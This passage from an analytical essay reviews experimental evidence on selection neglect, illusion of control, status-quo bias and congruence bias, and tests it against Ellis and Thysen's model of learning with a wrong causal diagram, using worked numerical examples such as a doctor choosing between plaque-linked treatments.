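Esponda and Vespa found that the effect was smaller than expected because participants gave more weight to rounds in which their vote was decisive. After seeing a bad risky project, participants lowered their thresholds by 0.092 on average if their vote had mattered, and by 0.024 if it hadn't. In the model that best fits their choices, the median participant gives a decisive round between four and five times the weight of any other round. At that weight, a risk-neutral person's threshold would be about 2.2 instead of 3. Lowering it to 2, where it would be with random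 computers, would take a weight of 8, because only a third of rounds are decisive.

Ellis and Thysen cite this experiment as evidence of selection neglect, and it supports their assumption that people take records at face value. But the people in their model give every record equal weight, while the participants paid more attention to the results of their own decisions. This partly protected them from the bias, although they didn't know why.

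### Six numbers, some of them hidden

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) used a simpler task, in which participants could work out almost exactly what was missing. The computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants estimated their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. A news source that mostly reports what its audience already believes selects information in the same way.

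In one round, the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. If someone saw 150 first and guessed "above", she then saw 110, 150 and 110, but not 50 or 90. She knew that each hidden number had to be 50, 70 or 90, so she should have counted each as 70 and answered 110. The median answer was 120, halfway between 110 and 130, the average of the four visible numbers.

A control group received the same information, except that the computer displayed a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number. Their median answer was 110, the correct answer. Across eight such rounds, participants with hidden numbers gave estimates about halfway between the correct answer and the average of the numbers they saw. Their expected earnings from these estimates were €6.33, compared with €10.32 in the control group.

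The halfway figure is an average over people who behaved differently. Enke looked for the rule that best described each participant and found that 60% were closest either to the correct calculation or to averaging the visible numbers. Among those who followed a stable rule, 87% did exactly one or the other. A model in which everyone neglects selection to the same degree would fit the average well but misdescribe most individuals.

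As in Ellis and Thysen's model, participants' own choices determined what they saw. The experiment shows participants misreading a sample that they helped to select. But their final estimates had no effect on later data, so it doesn't show whether such mistakes could reinforce themselves.

### Wrong model, inattention or hard reasoning

These results could have at least three explanations. People may have a wrong causal model, for example that the computers' votes are unrelated to the project's quality. They may have the right model but fail to think of the missing cases when they decide. Or they may think of those cases but be unable to reason about what would have happened in them.

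Many participants in the Berlin game and in Enke's task neglected selection even though they had a correct description of how the data arose and had passed a test on it, so a false belief about that process is unlikely to be the whole problem. Esponda and Vespa's participants had no such description, so a wrong model remains a plausible account of their behaviour. They did partly recognise that the computers' votes were informed. They estimated that a computer would miss a good project 36% of the time, which is less often than random voting would but above the true rate of zero.

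If people simply don't think of what they can't see, three further things should happen, and Enke tested each of them:

- They should ignore hidden numbers even when nobody has selected them. In one version, participants saw four numbers chosen at random while four others stayed hidden. They should have counted each hidden number as 100, but a considerable fraction again averaged only the visible ones.
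- They should do worse when other parts of the task take up their attention. In another pair of versions, anyone who had guessed "above" knew that every hidden number was a 70. Neglect was much more common when the visible numbers were awkward ones such as 104, 128 and 136 than when they were all 70 or 130.
- A reminder should help. A note on the screen about the numbers they couldn't see cut neglect by about half.

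Barron and colleagues also found less naivety when the process behind the data was simpler, although a good deal remained.

Difficulty with hypothetical reasoning instead predicts that people will struggle whenever they must condition on an event such as casting the decisive vote. Earlier experiments give this some support. At least half of the participants failed to reason correctly about such events even when told all the relevant probabilities, which removes the problem of biased records. But this difficulty can't explain why people neglect randomly hidden numbers, because accounting for them requires no such reasoning. Esponda and Vespa's participants didn't have to imagine anything either, since the decisive rounds were on their screens.

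Inattention is therefore the best-supported explanation for Enke's task. It may not carry over to the voting experiment, where a reminder that some outcomes are missing wouldn't tell participants which way the sample is biased. To work that out, they would also have to think about why the computers voted as they did, and a causal story might help. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a similar result for a standard puzzle about mammograms, in which people tend to forget how rare the disease is. People forgot less often when the puzzle explained that harmless cysts cause false alarms.

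Inattention and a wrong causal model overlap as explanations, since a person's model can be wrong because something didn't come to mind. Her choices would then look the same as those of someone with a firm but false belief, but they would be easier to change. Under Ellis and Thysen's fixed diagram, neither a reminder nor harder arithmetic should make any difference, but both did. The diagram a person uses therefore seems to depend partly on her situation.

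### Managers and money

Selection neglect might still be a problem mainly for students playing for small sums, though some evidence suggests that small stakes don't fully explain it. In the voting experiment, a naive, risk-neutral participant would have earned about 94% of what a perfect one would, so there was little to gain by thinking harder. But participants did fairly well when the computers voted at random, even though the incentives were similarly small. Ambuehl and colleagues also cite several studies in which errors of judgment shrank only slightly, or not at all, when experimenters raised the stakes by orders of magnitude.

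Experience may not help much either. In 2018, Denrell surveyed evidence that managers neglect selection. Managers are especially exposed to this problem because failed companies are not around to study. Suppose a bold strategy earns 30 half the time and loses 20 the other half, while a cautious one always earns 5. Both earn 5 on average. If companies that lose money close, a manager who compares the survivors will find that the bold ones earn six times as much as the cautious ones.

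An employer who learns only from his own staff could be harder to correct than this manager, who needs to find out about the companies that closed. If someone pointed out to the employer that most of his graduates come from group A, and he adjusted for it, the share of staff he hires from A would fall from 70% to 65%. To reach 50%, he would also have to doubt that a degree means the same thing in both groups, and a reminder about missing cases would not prompt him to do that.

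## Illusion of control

The employer who hires mostly from group A thinks that choosing that group makes his staff more productive, although the two groups are equally productive. This is an *illusion of control*, the belief that one's action affects an outcome that it doesn't affect. In a starker case that Ellis and Thysen derive from their model, a doctor strongly prefers one of two treatments that work equally well. Psychologists have studied the illusion since the 1970s, but mostly with lottery tickets, light bulbs and imaginary medicines. Their participants may not be making the same mistake as the doctor.

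### Lottery tickets

In *The Illusion of Control*, the psychologist Ellen Langer (1975) defined the illusion as expecting a higher chance of success than the true odds justify. She predicted that people would be too confident in a game of chance if it had features of a game of skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity or active involvement.

In her best-known experiment, office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, which was a card with a picture of a football player. Of the 53 buyers, 27 chose their own card and 26 took the card the experimenter gave them. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked how much they would want for selling the ticket back. Those who had chosen their card wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. The prize was about $50, so a ticket was worth about a dollar on average.

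In another of Langer's experiments, participants did not choose their tickets. Some learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days, and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap everyone's ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Among those who had learned their numbers slowly, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) points out that the illusion can lead people to turn down a better option.

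But a high asking price doesn't prove that a ticket's owner misjudges the odds. The owner may like the player on the card, or expect to feel terrible if she sells the ticket and it wins. People also tend to ask more for things because they own them. These motives are less convincing as explanations for the slow learners, who also said they were more confident of winning.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) therefore measured beliefs about the odds more directly, in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one of them, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won if the computer drew one of their numbers. On a nine-point scale, the choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the others at 5.45. In another, participants received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on one number. They bet 21 cents on average, whether or not they had chosen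 the number. Choice also made no difference with roulette colours, with lotteries whose odds nobody knew, or with identical-looking chocolates.

In later experiments, the computer hid a prize in one of several boxes, and a minority of the choosers rated their own box as more likely to contain it. But when the experimenters also asked for ratings before the choice, they found that these people had already favoured that box. Such existing preferences can mislead an experimenter. Suppose 30% of people think the middle of three tickets is the luckiest. If everyone chooses a ticket, all of these people will take the middle one. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only a third of them, or 10% of all participants, will get it. The choosers will be more optimistic on average, even though choosing did not change anyone's beliefs.

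Clark and Wohl accept this result but doubt that it refutes Langer. Real lottery players pick birthdays and avoid sequences such as 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they already think some numbers are better than others. They still have a false belief, but they have it before they choose. A much smaller experiment, *Active involvement, not illusory control, increases risk taking in a gambling game*, found that choice increased illusory control among 100 participants, but this didn't lead them to take more risks.

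### Medicines that do nothing

In a second line of research, people act many times and see what happens, so they learn from data as the doctor does. Psychologists measure the true effect of the action as

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action}).$$

If 80% of patients recover with a medicine and 50% without it, the difference, ΔP, is 0.3. According to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (2024), people are good at detecting positive and negative effects, but they tend to see a positive effect when ΔP is zero.

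People are more likely to overestimate their control over an outcome if it is common. The review *Illusions of causality* (2015) describes many experiments in which an outcome occurred by chance either 75% or 25% of the time, whatever participants did. The illusion was consistently stronger at 75%. This may be why alternative medicine is popular for back pain, which often goes away by itself.

The illusion also depends on how often people act. A blog article, Mapping Ignorance's *The illusion of control*, describes an experiment that the psychologists Ion Yarritu, Helena Matute and Miguel Vadillo published in 2014. Participants saw the records of 100 imaginary patients, one at a time, and decided whether to give each of them a medicine. The medicine did nothing, and 80% of patients recovered with or without it. Half of the participants had seven doses for every ten patients, and the other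 half had three. If they used all their doses, they would on average have seen these results:

| Patients | Seven doses per ten patients | Three doses per ten patients |
|---|---|---|
| Treated and recovered | 56 | 24 |
| Treated and still ill | 14 | 6 |
| Untreated and recovered | 24 | 56 |
| Untreated and still ill | 6 | 14 |
| ΔP | 0 | 0 |

Participants with more doses thought the medicine was more effective, although ΔP is zero in both columns. They saw more than twice as many patients take the medicine and recover, and people seem to give such coincidences too much weight. The patients who fit the idea that the medicine works are those who took it and recovered and those who didn't take it and stayed ill. Someone who just counted these patients would find 62 out of 100 in the first column and 38 out of 100 in the second.

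Each participant also had a partner who watched the same screen but made no choices. The partners' ratings followed the same pattern, so the illusion seems to come from the data people see rather than from acting.

When participants can choose how many patients to treat, those who use the medicine more rate it as more effective. The correlation was 0.42 in *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*. People with a gambling problem rated a useless medicine 70.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 57.2 for other people, although the task had nothing to do with gambling.

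*Reducing the causal illusion* (2025) compared a scarce supply of medicine with a plentiful one. The illusion was weaker when medicine was scarce, and a statistical analysis attributed this to participants treating fewer patients. Offering them an incentive made no detectable difference.

These results suggest a loop in which people who believe in a medicine use it more, see more recoveries after using it, and come to believe in it more strongly. Some evidence supports the step from belief to action. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* (2020), people felt more control over a light bulb when it lit up more often, and those who felt more in control persisted longer once the rewards declined.

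Expectations can also affect judgments without changing behaviour. *Beyond mediation* (Vera, Montoro and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 150 psychology students. Those who expected more of a medicine had a stronger illusion, partly because of how they used it and partly for reasons unrelated to use. In the experiments on scientific instruction, telling people how many patients recover without treatment lowered their ratings of a treatment directly, not by making them use it less.

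Some students in the online experiment treated every patient, and some treated none. Neither group could work out ΔP, since each saw outcomes only with the treatment or only without it. A student who treated everyone and saw most of them recover could therefore keep believing in the treatment for lack of evidence against it. Ellis and Thysen's model rules out this lack of evidence, because logit choice gives every action a positive probability.

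### Three equally good treatments

Ellis and Thysen's doctor, who again thinks that treatment works only through plaque, compares treatments that she has used many times. There are three of them, named after the Greek letters iota, pi and nu:

| Treatment | Plaque, healthy | Plaque, diseased | No plaque, healthy | No plaque, diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ι | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| π | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
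| ν | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Each treatment leaves half of the patients healthy, so her choice makes no difference to their health. Under ι everyone has plaque, and it tells her nothing about health. Under π plaque goes with good health, and under ν it goes with disease. (Strictly speaking, the model doesn't allow the zeros in this table, but adding a little random variation to each treatment removes them without changing the argument.)

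Suppose first that only ι and π are available, and let *r* be the share of her patients on π. All the patients on ι have plaque, as do half of those on π, so plaque occurs in 1 − *r*/2 of her records. Half of the patients on each treatment have plaque and are healthy, which makes one half of all her records. Among patients with plaque, the share who are healthy is therefore

$$\frac{1/2}{1 - r/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

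Nobody without plaque is healthy, so she concludes that plaque is good for patients. Since ι always leads to plaque, she predicts that it will leave 1/(2 − *r*) of patients healthy. She predicts half that share for π, which leads to plaque half the time.

Her utility is 6 for a healthy patient and 0 for a diseased one. Under logit choice, the logarithm of the ratio between two shares equals the difference in predicted utility, so

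$$\ln\frac{1-r}{r} = 6\left(\frac{1}{2-r} - \frac{1}{2(2-r)}\right) = \frac{3}{2-r}.$$

As *r* rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they are equal only at *r* ≈ 0.16. She gives π to about 16% of her patients and ι to the other 84%. She expects 54% of patients to be healthy on ι and 27% on π, but the true figure is 50% for both. Ellis and Thysen point out that she would pay extra to choose the treatment.

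Her choices weaken this illusion slightly. If she had given the two treatments equally often, she would have predicted 67% for ι and 33% for π, and would have wanted to give π to only 12% of patients. But the less she uses π, the fewer patients she sees who have both plaque and good health, so the gap between her predictions shrinks from 33 points to 27.

Now suppose ν becomes available too. It leads to plaque as often as π does, so she expects the same results from both and uses them equally often. Let *g* be the share of patients on each, which leaves 1 − 2*g* for ι. Among patients with plaque, the share who are healthy is now

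$$\frac{(1-2g)/2 + g/2}{(1-2g) + g/2 + g/2} = \frac{(1-g)/2}{1-g} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The patients without plaque come in equal numbers from π, where they are diseased, and ν, where they are healthy. Half of them are therefore healthy too. Plaque now seems irrelevant, so she predicts 50% for every treatment and gives each to a third of her patients. Her predictions are right, although her diagram is still wrong.

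An explanation based on how often people act would not predict this change, because the doctor treats every patient and half of them are healthy both before and after ν becomes available. In her model, a third useless treatment removes the illusion because it changes the apparent effect of plaque.

### Regularity

The share of patients on π rises from 16% to 33% when ν becomes available. This violates *regularity*, the condition that adding an option to a menu never makes a person more likely to choose one already on it.

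Any *random utility model* satisfies regularity. In such a model, a person ranks all the options on each occasion and takes the highest-ranked one available. Her ranking may vary from one occasion to the next, but it doesn't depend on what is available. Suppose she ranks π above ι for 16 patients out of 100. She chooses π from all three treatments only when she ranks it above both ι and ν, so she chooses it for at most those 16 patients. No mixture of rankings could lead her to choose it for 33.

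This rules out many explanations of odd behaviour. For instance, Ellis and Thysen mention Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti's well-known model of limited attention, in which people overlook some of their options at random. It is a random utility model, so it can't describe this doctor. She also violates Luce's choice axiom, since the ratio of ι to π starts at about 5 and falls to 1.

Real people sometimes violate regularity too. In the decoy effect, they choose a product more often when a clearly inferior version is on sale beside it. The model can produce this pattern, but only if adding the decoy changes what the person infers from her data. If shoppers respond to a decoy the first time they see the products, without any records of past purchases, they must be doing it for another reason.

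### What the model needs

As with the supplement, the doctor would avoid the illusion if her model had a direct arrow from action to outcome, because with enough data she would then estimate ΔP correctly.

The model can therefore produce an illusion of control only if the person believes that her action works through a mediator. Her action must really affect the mediator, and the mediator must be associated with the outcome in her data. The useless supplement meets both conditions because it hides a symptom associated with the disease.

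The model explains some illusions of control at slot machines but not others. Clark and Wohl describe a button that lets players stop the reels, although the machine has already determined the result by then. Many players feel responsible when they press it and win. A player might believe that the button affects where the reels stop, and thereby whether she wins. With enough data she would learn that it doesn't affect where they stop, so the model doesn't explain her illusion.

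The model works better for machines that let players bet on several lines at once. Betting on more lines makes wins smaller and more frequent but leaves the average return the same. Suppose a dollar on one line wins on one spin in ten and pays $9, while a dollar spread over several lines wins on three spins in ten and pays $3. Either way, the player gets back 90 cents on average.

Now suppose she thinks that the number of lines affects how often she wins but not the size of her wins. If she plays both ways equally often, her average win is $4.50. She therefore expects a return of 45 cents from one line and $1.35 from several, and would think she could make money by playing several lines.

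The medical experiments don't include a mediator. Participants see who took the medicine and who recovered, and the natural diagram is a single arrow from medicine to recovery. With that diagram, the model predicts no illusion once participants have seen enough patients. If they still have an illusion at that point, they must be estimating the effect incorrectly, and the model assumes people estimate it perfectly.

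A different wrong diagram might still explain the result. Participants who only read the records might suspect that doctors gave the medicine to the sickest patients. They could then reasonably conclude from equal recovery rates that the medicine works. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (2025) tested this by telling some participants that chance had determined who was treated. Their illusion was no weaker, so a suspected confounder is probably not the main cause.

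The experiments also found that people who act more often have stronger illusions. The model can predict this or the opposite, depending on the diagram. The employer thinks more highly of group A the more he hires from it, but the supplement looks less effective the more often a person takes it. The finding is therefore evidence for or against the model only if we know which diagram people have in mind.

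The model fits Langer's office workers even less well. They held one ticket each in a single lottery and had no records of how chosen and assigned tickets had done in the past, so their choices can't have produced misleading data. They may have carried over a belief from games of skill, where choosing well helps, but the model doesn't describe how people transfer beliefs between settings.

It also can't explain overconfidence in Langer's sense. Because the doctor's diagram is perfect, her forecasts average to the true 50% across all her prescriptions. She wrongly thinks that her choice matters, but she doesn't expect too many successes overall.

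### Other explanations

Chance differences in a small sample can't explain why participants with more doses had a stronger illusion. Suppose each of the 100 imaginary patients recovers with a probability of 80%, and 70 of them take the medicine. In about three experiments out of ten, the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients would differ by nine percentage points or more by chance. But the difference would favour the medicine only half the time, and it would be just as large with 30 treated patients as with 70.

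Chance errors do raise the average rating if the scale runs only from "no effect" to "very effective". Someone who thinks the medicine is harmful has to answer "no effect", so negative errors disappear and positive ones remain. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2023) found that such scales exaggerate the illusion. But this affects both dose groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them either.

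Chance better explains the illusion when people have little time to judge. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, asked 48 adults to move a hand in a circle, out of sight, while watching a dot on a screen for two seconds. On half of the trials the dot followed the hand, and on the others it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and 36% of the trials where they didn't. They made most of their false claims when the replayed movement happened to resemble their own.

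A statistical model based only on these chance resemblances explained 66.5% of the variation in how strong people's illusions were. Adding a general tendency to claim control raised this only to 66.9%. But when Yon and colleagues simulated participants who relied on resemblance alone, the simulated bias was only about a third as large as the real one.

People may also claim control over outcomes they can tell they didn't cause. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2024), 371 students clicked on a circle and then gained points, lost points or saw no change. Their click caused this result on half of the trials. The students then chose between "I did it" and "I didn't do it", and earned points for correct answers. With practice, they answered correctly about 80% of the time, but they wrongly chose "I did it" more often than "I didn't do it", especially after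 a gain. This bias was stronger among students who were better at telling whether they had caused the result, so it can't come only from a failure to see what caused it.

A preference for taking credit for gains fits an older theory that the illusion protects self-esteem. But self-esteem can't be essential, because the partners who only watched someone else treat patients had the same illusion. Their illusion is also hard to reconcile with the psychologist Suzanne Thompson's theory, in which people judge their control partly by whether they intended the outcome. The partners had no action of their own to judge. Karsten's *Exploring the motivational basis of the illusion of control* turns Thompson's theory into a questionnaire.

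The best explanation for the illusion with imaginary medicines is therefore that people give too much weight to cases where the action and the outcome occur together, and that their expectations add to the effect. This explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to ask people to find out how much control they have. When experimenters do this, people act about half the time and judge their control accurately, whereas people who are trying to produce the outcome act at almost every opportunity and overestimate their control.

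The same advice would make the doctor's illusion worse. If she gave ι and π to equal numbers of patients but still judged them by plaque, the difference she perceived between them would grow from 27 points to 33. An experiment could therefore distinguish between the two explanations by giving people a mediator to watch and checking whether more balanced choices weaken or strengthen the illusion.

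## Status-quo bias and congruence bias

Patients lose nothing if their doctor wrongly prefers one of several equally good treatments, but in another of Ellis and Thysen's examples, her mistake harms them. The same doctor, who thinks that treatment works only through plaque, can settle on a treatment that leaves most of her patients ill, although the alternative would cure them all. They say that she shows *status-quo bias*, a tendency to keep a current or previous choice more than its merits warrant, and *congruence bias*, a tendency to test a favoured hypothesis but not its alternatives. Experimenters have long studied both biases, and the people in their experiments behave only partly like this doctor.

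### One doctor, three possible habits

The two treatments have these effects:

| Treatment | Plaque, healthy | Plaque, diseased | No plaque, healthy | No plaque, diseased | Healthy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0% | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| *b* | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

(A little random variation would again remove the zeros.)

Plaque is a good sign in patients on *b* and a bad sign in patients on *a*, so what the doctor concludes about it depends on how many of each she has treated. Let *r* be the share of her patients on *a*. The patients with plaque are everyone on *b*, all healthy, and half of those on *a*, all diseased. The share of them who are healthy is therefore

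$$\frac{1-r}{(1-r) + r/2} = \frac{2-2r}{2-r}.$$

All the patients without plaque took *a*, and three quarters of them are healthy.

Since *b* always leads to plaque, she predicts that it will leave (2 − 2*r*)/(2 − *r*) of patients healthy. Half of the patients on *a* get plaque, so for *a* she takes the average of that share and three quarters. The advantage she sees in *a* is half the difference between three quarters and the share. Her utility is 30 for a healthy patient and 0 for a diseased one, so the logit rule gives

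$$15\left(0.75 - \frac{2-2r}{2-r}\right) = \ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

This equation has three solutions:

| Share of patients on *a* | Predicted healthy on *a* | Predicted healthy on *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 87% | 99% |
| 34% | 77% | 79% |
| over 99.99% | 37.5% | almost 0% |

(Ellis and Thysen round the lowest and highest shares loosely, to 0.02 and 0.99.) A doctor at the first solution greatly overrates *a* but hardly ever prescribes it. A doctor at the last solution is right about *a* but as wrong as possible about *b*, which she prescribes to about one patient in 77,000.

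To see which of these habits can last, compare the share of patients on *a* in her current records with the share she would choose after studying them:

| Share on *a* in her records | Share she then gives *a* |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 60% | 94% |

Near 34%, one extra percentage point in her records raises the share she chooses by about 2.5 points, so any small departure grows. Near 3%, an extra point raises the share by only 0.2 points, and near 100% it has almost no effect, so small departures shrink. The middle solution is therefore unstable, and the other two are stable.

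Her early habits determine what share of her patients end up on *a*. Suppose that once a year she reviews only the past year's records. If she starts with 30% of her patients on *a*, the share falls to 25%, 17%, 8% and 4%, and settles at 3%. If she starts with 40%, it rises to 50%, 78% and 99.7%. Reviewing all her records each time would slow these changes without altering their direction.

If she starts by giving each treatment to half of her patients, everyone on *b* recovers and fewer than four in ten of those on *a* do, yet she still ends up giving *a* to nearly everybody. She moves away from any mixture except the three in the table, and her history determines only which way she goes, so she isn't simply repeating what she did before.

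Her history matters only if the stakes are high. The two better solutions disappear if her utility from a healthy patient is below about 20. At 10, she ends up giving *a* to 97% of patients wherever she starts, because she follows her beliefs less closely when less is at stake. Even if she had given *b* to everyone, she would next give *a* to 22% of her patients, and the half of them who developed plaque and fell ill would make plaque look more harmful.

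### Inherited investments and leased aircraft

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, reported the first experiments on the bias. They gave questionnaires to 486 students in Boston and at Harvard, most of them in the first year of an MBA. In one question, a student has inherited a large sum of money from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments. In other versions, the great-uncle has already put much of the money into one of the four, and the student decides whether to move it. The question says that taxes and commissions would be insignificant, so the options are the same in every version. These were the shares of students who chose each investment:

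| Investment | Already held | Nothing held yet | Another one held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury securities | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Some of these figures come from fewer than 20 students, but the pattern recurred across questions about safety budgets, job offers, prisons and car colour. In 46 of 66 comparisons, an option was most popular when it was the status quo, less popular when no option was, and least popular when another option was.

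Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in two equations. If a share *p* of people choose an option when nothing is the status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83*p* choose it when it is the status quo and 0.83*p* when something else is. With two equally popular options, 59% of people choose the status quo and 41% choose the alternative. With four, 38.5% choose the status quo instead of 25%. Unpopular options gain the most, proportionally, from being the status quo.

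Most of this has held up. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 627 Americans recruited online. They found strong support for the bias in the budget, investment and job questions, but not in the car-colour question.

Like Langer's office workers, the students had no records of past choices and their results, so the plaque doctor's mistake can't explain why merely labelling an option as the current one made it more popular.

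Another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's tasks came closer, because the students' own earlier choices set the status quo. Each student ran a regional airline and leased aircraft for two years, with no cost for changing the fleet between them. Some received a forecast of good business conditions for the first year and bad ones for the second, and others received the forecasts in the opposite order. In the version that Samuelson and Zeckhauser designed to give the cleanest test, these shares of students chose a large fleet:

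| Forecast | In the first year | In the second year, after the opposite forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 87% | 66% |
| Bad | 62% | 79% |

The first year's fleet influenced the second year's, but only two of the four versions of the task produced statistically significant effects. In one of the others, the differences ran slightly opposite to the expected direction. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute this to an option with extra advertising, which students liked regardless of the forecast.

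In this task, the students had already made one choice, but they still had no records of how their first fleet had performed. They received a new forecast between the two decisions instead. The doctor has only such records, and she feels no attachment to what she prescribed last year.

### Health plans and pensions

Outside the laboratory, people do live with the results of their choices. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied 9,185 Harvard employees, who could change their health plan every year. In 1980, 62% of them had the Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, which let patients choose their own doctors. Its share had halved by 1986, after several competing plans arrived or grew.

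That looks like people following their preferences, but most of the change came from new employees. In a typical year, fewer than 4% of employees switched plans. Long-standing employees were much more likely to have the old plan than newcomers of the same age:

| Age | Joined a plan in 1985–86 | Joined before 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
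| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

If newcomers' choices show what people of that age would pick when choosing afresh, many existing employees had kept a plan they would no longer have chosen. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculate that existing employees would have had to switch about ten times as often for their choices to resemble the newcomers'.

A weakness of the comparison is that changing plans can mean leaving a trusted doctor. Newcomers have no such doctor to lose, so some long-standing employees may have had good reasons to stay. Consistent with this, when Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced a cheaper plan with higher deductibles that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 people moved to it from the standard plan within a year, far more than moved to any of its competitors.

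Switching costs can't explain why so few members of a large American pension scheme for teachers changed how they divided new contributions between bonds and shares. They could do so once a year for free, and nearly all of those surveyed knew this. Only 28% of members had ever made a change, although the average member had belonged for 12 years and returns had varied widely. Only a third of those surveyed thought their original division had been an informed choice, and a quarter called it a guess.

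People who never change may still have what they want, so such inertia is not necessarily bias. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared new and long-standing members of the same age, they found mostly small differences. The largest were among people over 50, where new members put more into bonds. Samuelson and Zeckhauser conjecture that the long-standing members had kept a strategy that suited them when retirement was far off.

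### Why people keep what they have

The most familiar psychological explanation is *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Suppose one health plan offers a free choice of doctor and another has lower premiums, and someone values each advantage at $500 a year. If losses count double, switching plans feels like losing $1,000 to gain $500, so she would keep whichever plan she already has.

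Loss aversion also accounts for the gap between what people will pay for a thing and what they demand to part with it. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* describes an economist who bought wine at $10 a bottle and saw its price rise to $200. He would neither sell a bottle at that price nor buy another. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar gap when they asked students to imagine moving a firm between an old office and a better-located new one, with the landlord paying for the move. Measured on the same base, the students would pay about 10% more rent to move into the better building, but wanted about 22% less rent to move out of it.

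Samuelson and Zeckhauser doubt that loss aversion is the whole explanation, because the bias also appeared in questions that didn't describe gains and losses, such as those about the safety budget, the colour of the car and the airline. The budget result is the most secure of the three, since the car question failed to replicate and the airline task gave mixed results. But the budget question gives students little information to choose by, so they could reasonably suppose that whoever set the current budget had a reason for it.

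People may also start from the current position and adjust too little. Students acting as water commissioners in a drought gave a town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if their predecessor had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the predecessor had given it 300,000. Regret could matter too, since people tend to blame themselves more for harm that follows a change than for the same harm when they changed nothing. A real doctor might keep prescribing a familiar drug for this reason, even with correct beliefs about the alternatives.

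Inattentive people may not notice that they have a decision to make, or they may notice but compare their current option with only a few of the others. The questionnaires always spelled out the alternatives, and most members of the pension scheme knew they could change, so unawareness can't explain those results. Limited comparison is more plausible. Studying eight health plans is tedious, and a person who knows her own plan and looks at only two others will often keep it. Limited comparison would also help explain why the status quo's relative advantage grows with the number of options.

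### Telling a habit of belief from a habit of choice

All of these explanations concern how people choose, given what they believe. The doctor persists because of her beliefs, which come from her records. This difference gives an experimenter two ways to distinguish her case from the others.

One is to exchange the records of two doctors who have settled at different stable solutions. If the doctor who prescribes *a* to everyone studied her colleague's records, she would conclude that *b* leaves 99% of patients healthy and would immediately give it to 97% of hers. Someone who kept *a* because of loss aversion, regret or switching costs may already know that *b* is better, so the records would give her no such reason to change.

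The other is to change the stakes. Making a better option valuable enough should overcome a fixed cost of switching or paying attention. Loss aversion should be about equally strong at any scale, since multiplying all gains and losses by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. The doctor's history matters only at high stakes, because at low stakes she reaches the same outcome wherever she starts.

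The Harvard data are roughly like the exchange of records. If employees learned about health plans mainly from the pooled experience of everyone at the university, newcomers and longtime employees would have the same data, make the same mistakes and choose alike, but they chose very differently. The doctor's kind of mistake could still play a part if each employee learned only from her own medical history. But most employees had never tried most of the plans, so their problem would then be missing evidence, as it was for the shop owner who stopped charging $30.

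I would therefore not count the classic evidence on status-quo bias as support for the model. Ellis and Thysen describe a separate way that past choices can lead a person to keep making the same choice. It would be most plausible for someone who makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times and keeps track of the results, such as a doctor, a loan officer or a buyer for a shop.

### Wason's number rule

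For congruence bias, Ellis and Thysen cite the psychologist Peter Wason. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) introduced a task in which the experimenter has in mind a rule about sets of three numbers and tells participants that 2-4-6 fits it. Participants try to discover the rule by proposing other sets, and the experimenter tells them after each one whether it fits.

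Most people quickly think of a rule like "numbers that increase by two". They try 6-8-10, then perhaps 20-22-24, and hear "yes" each time. After several such answers they announce their rule, but the real rule is any three increasing numbers. Any three numbers that increase by two also fit the real rule, so these tests could never have produced a "no". If they had proposed 1-2-3, which their rule excludes, the "yes" would have shown them at once that their rule was wrong.

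Of the 29 participants, only six reached the right rule without first announcing a wrong one. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one reached no conclusion. Wason concluded that the nine were unable or unwilling to test their hypotheses.

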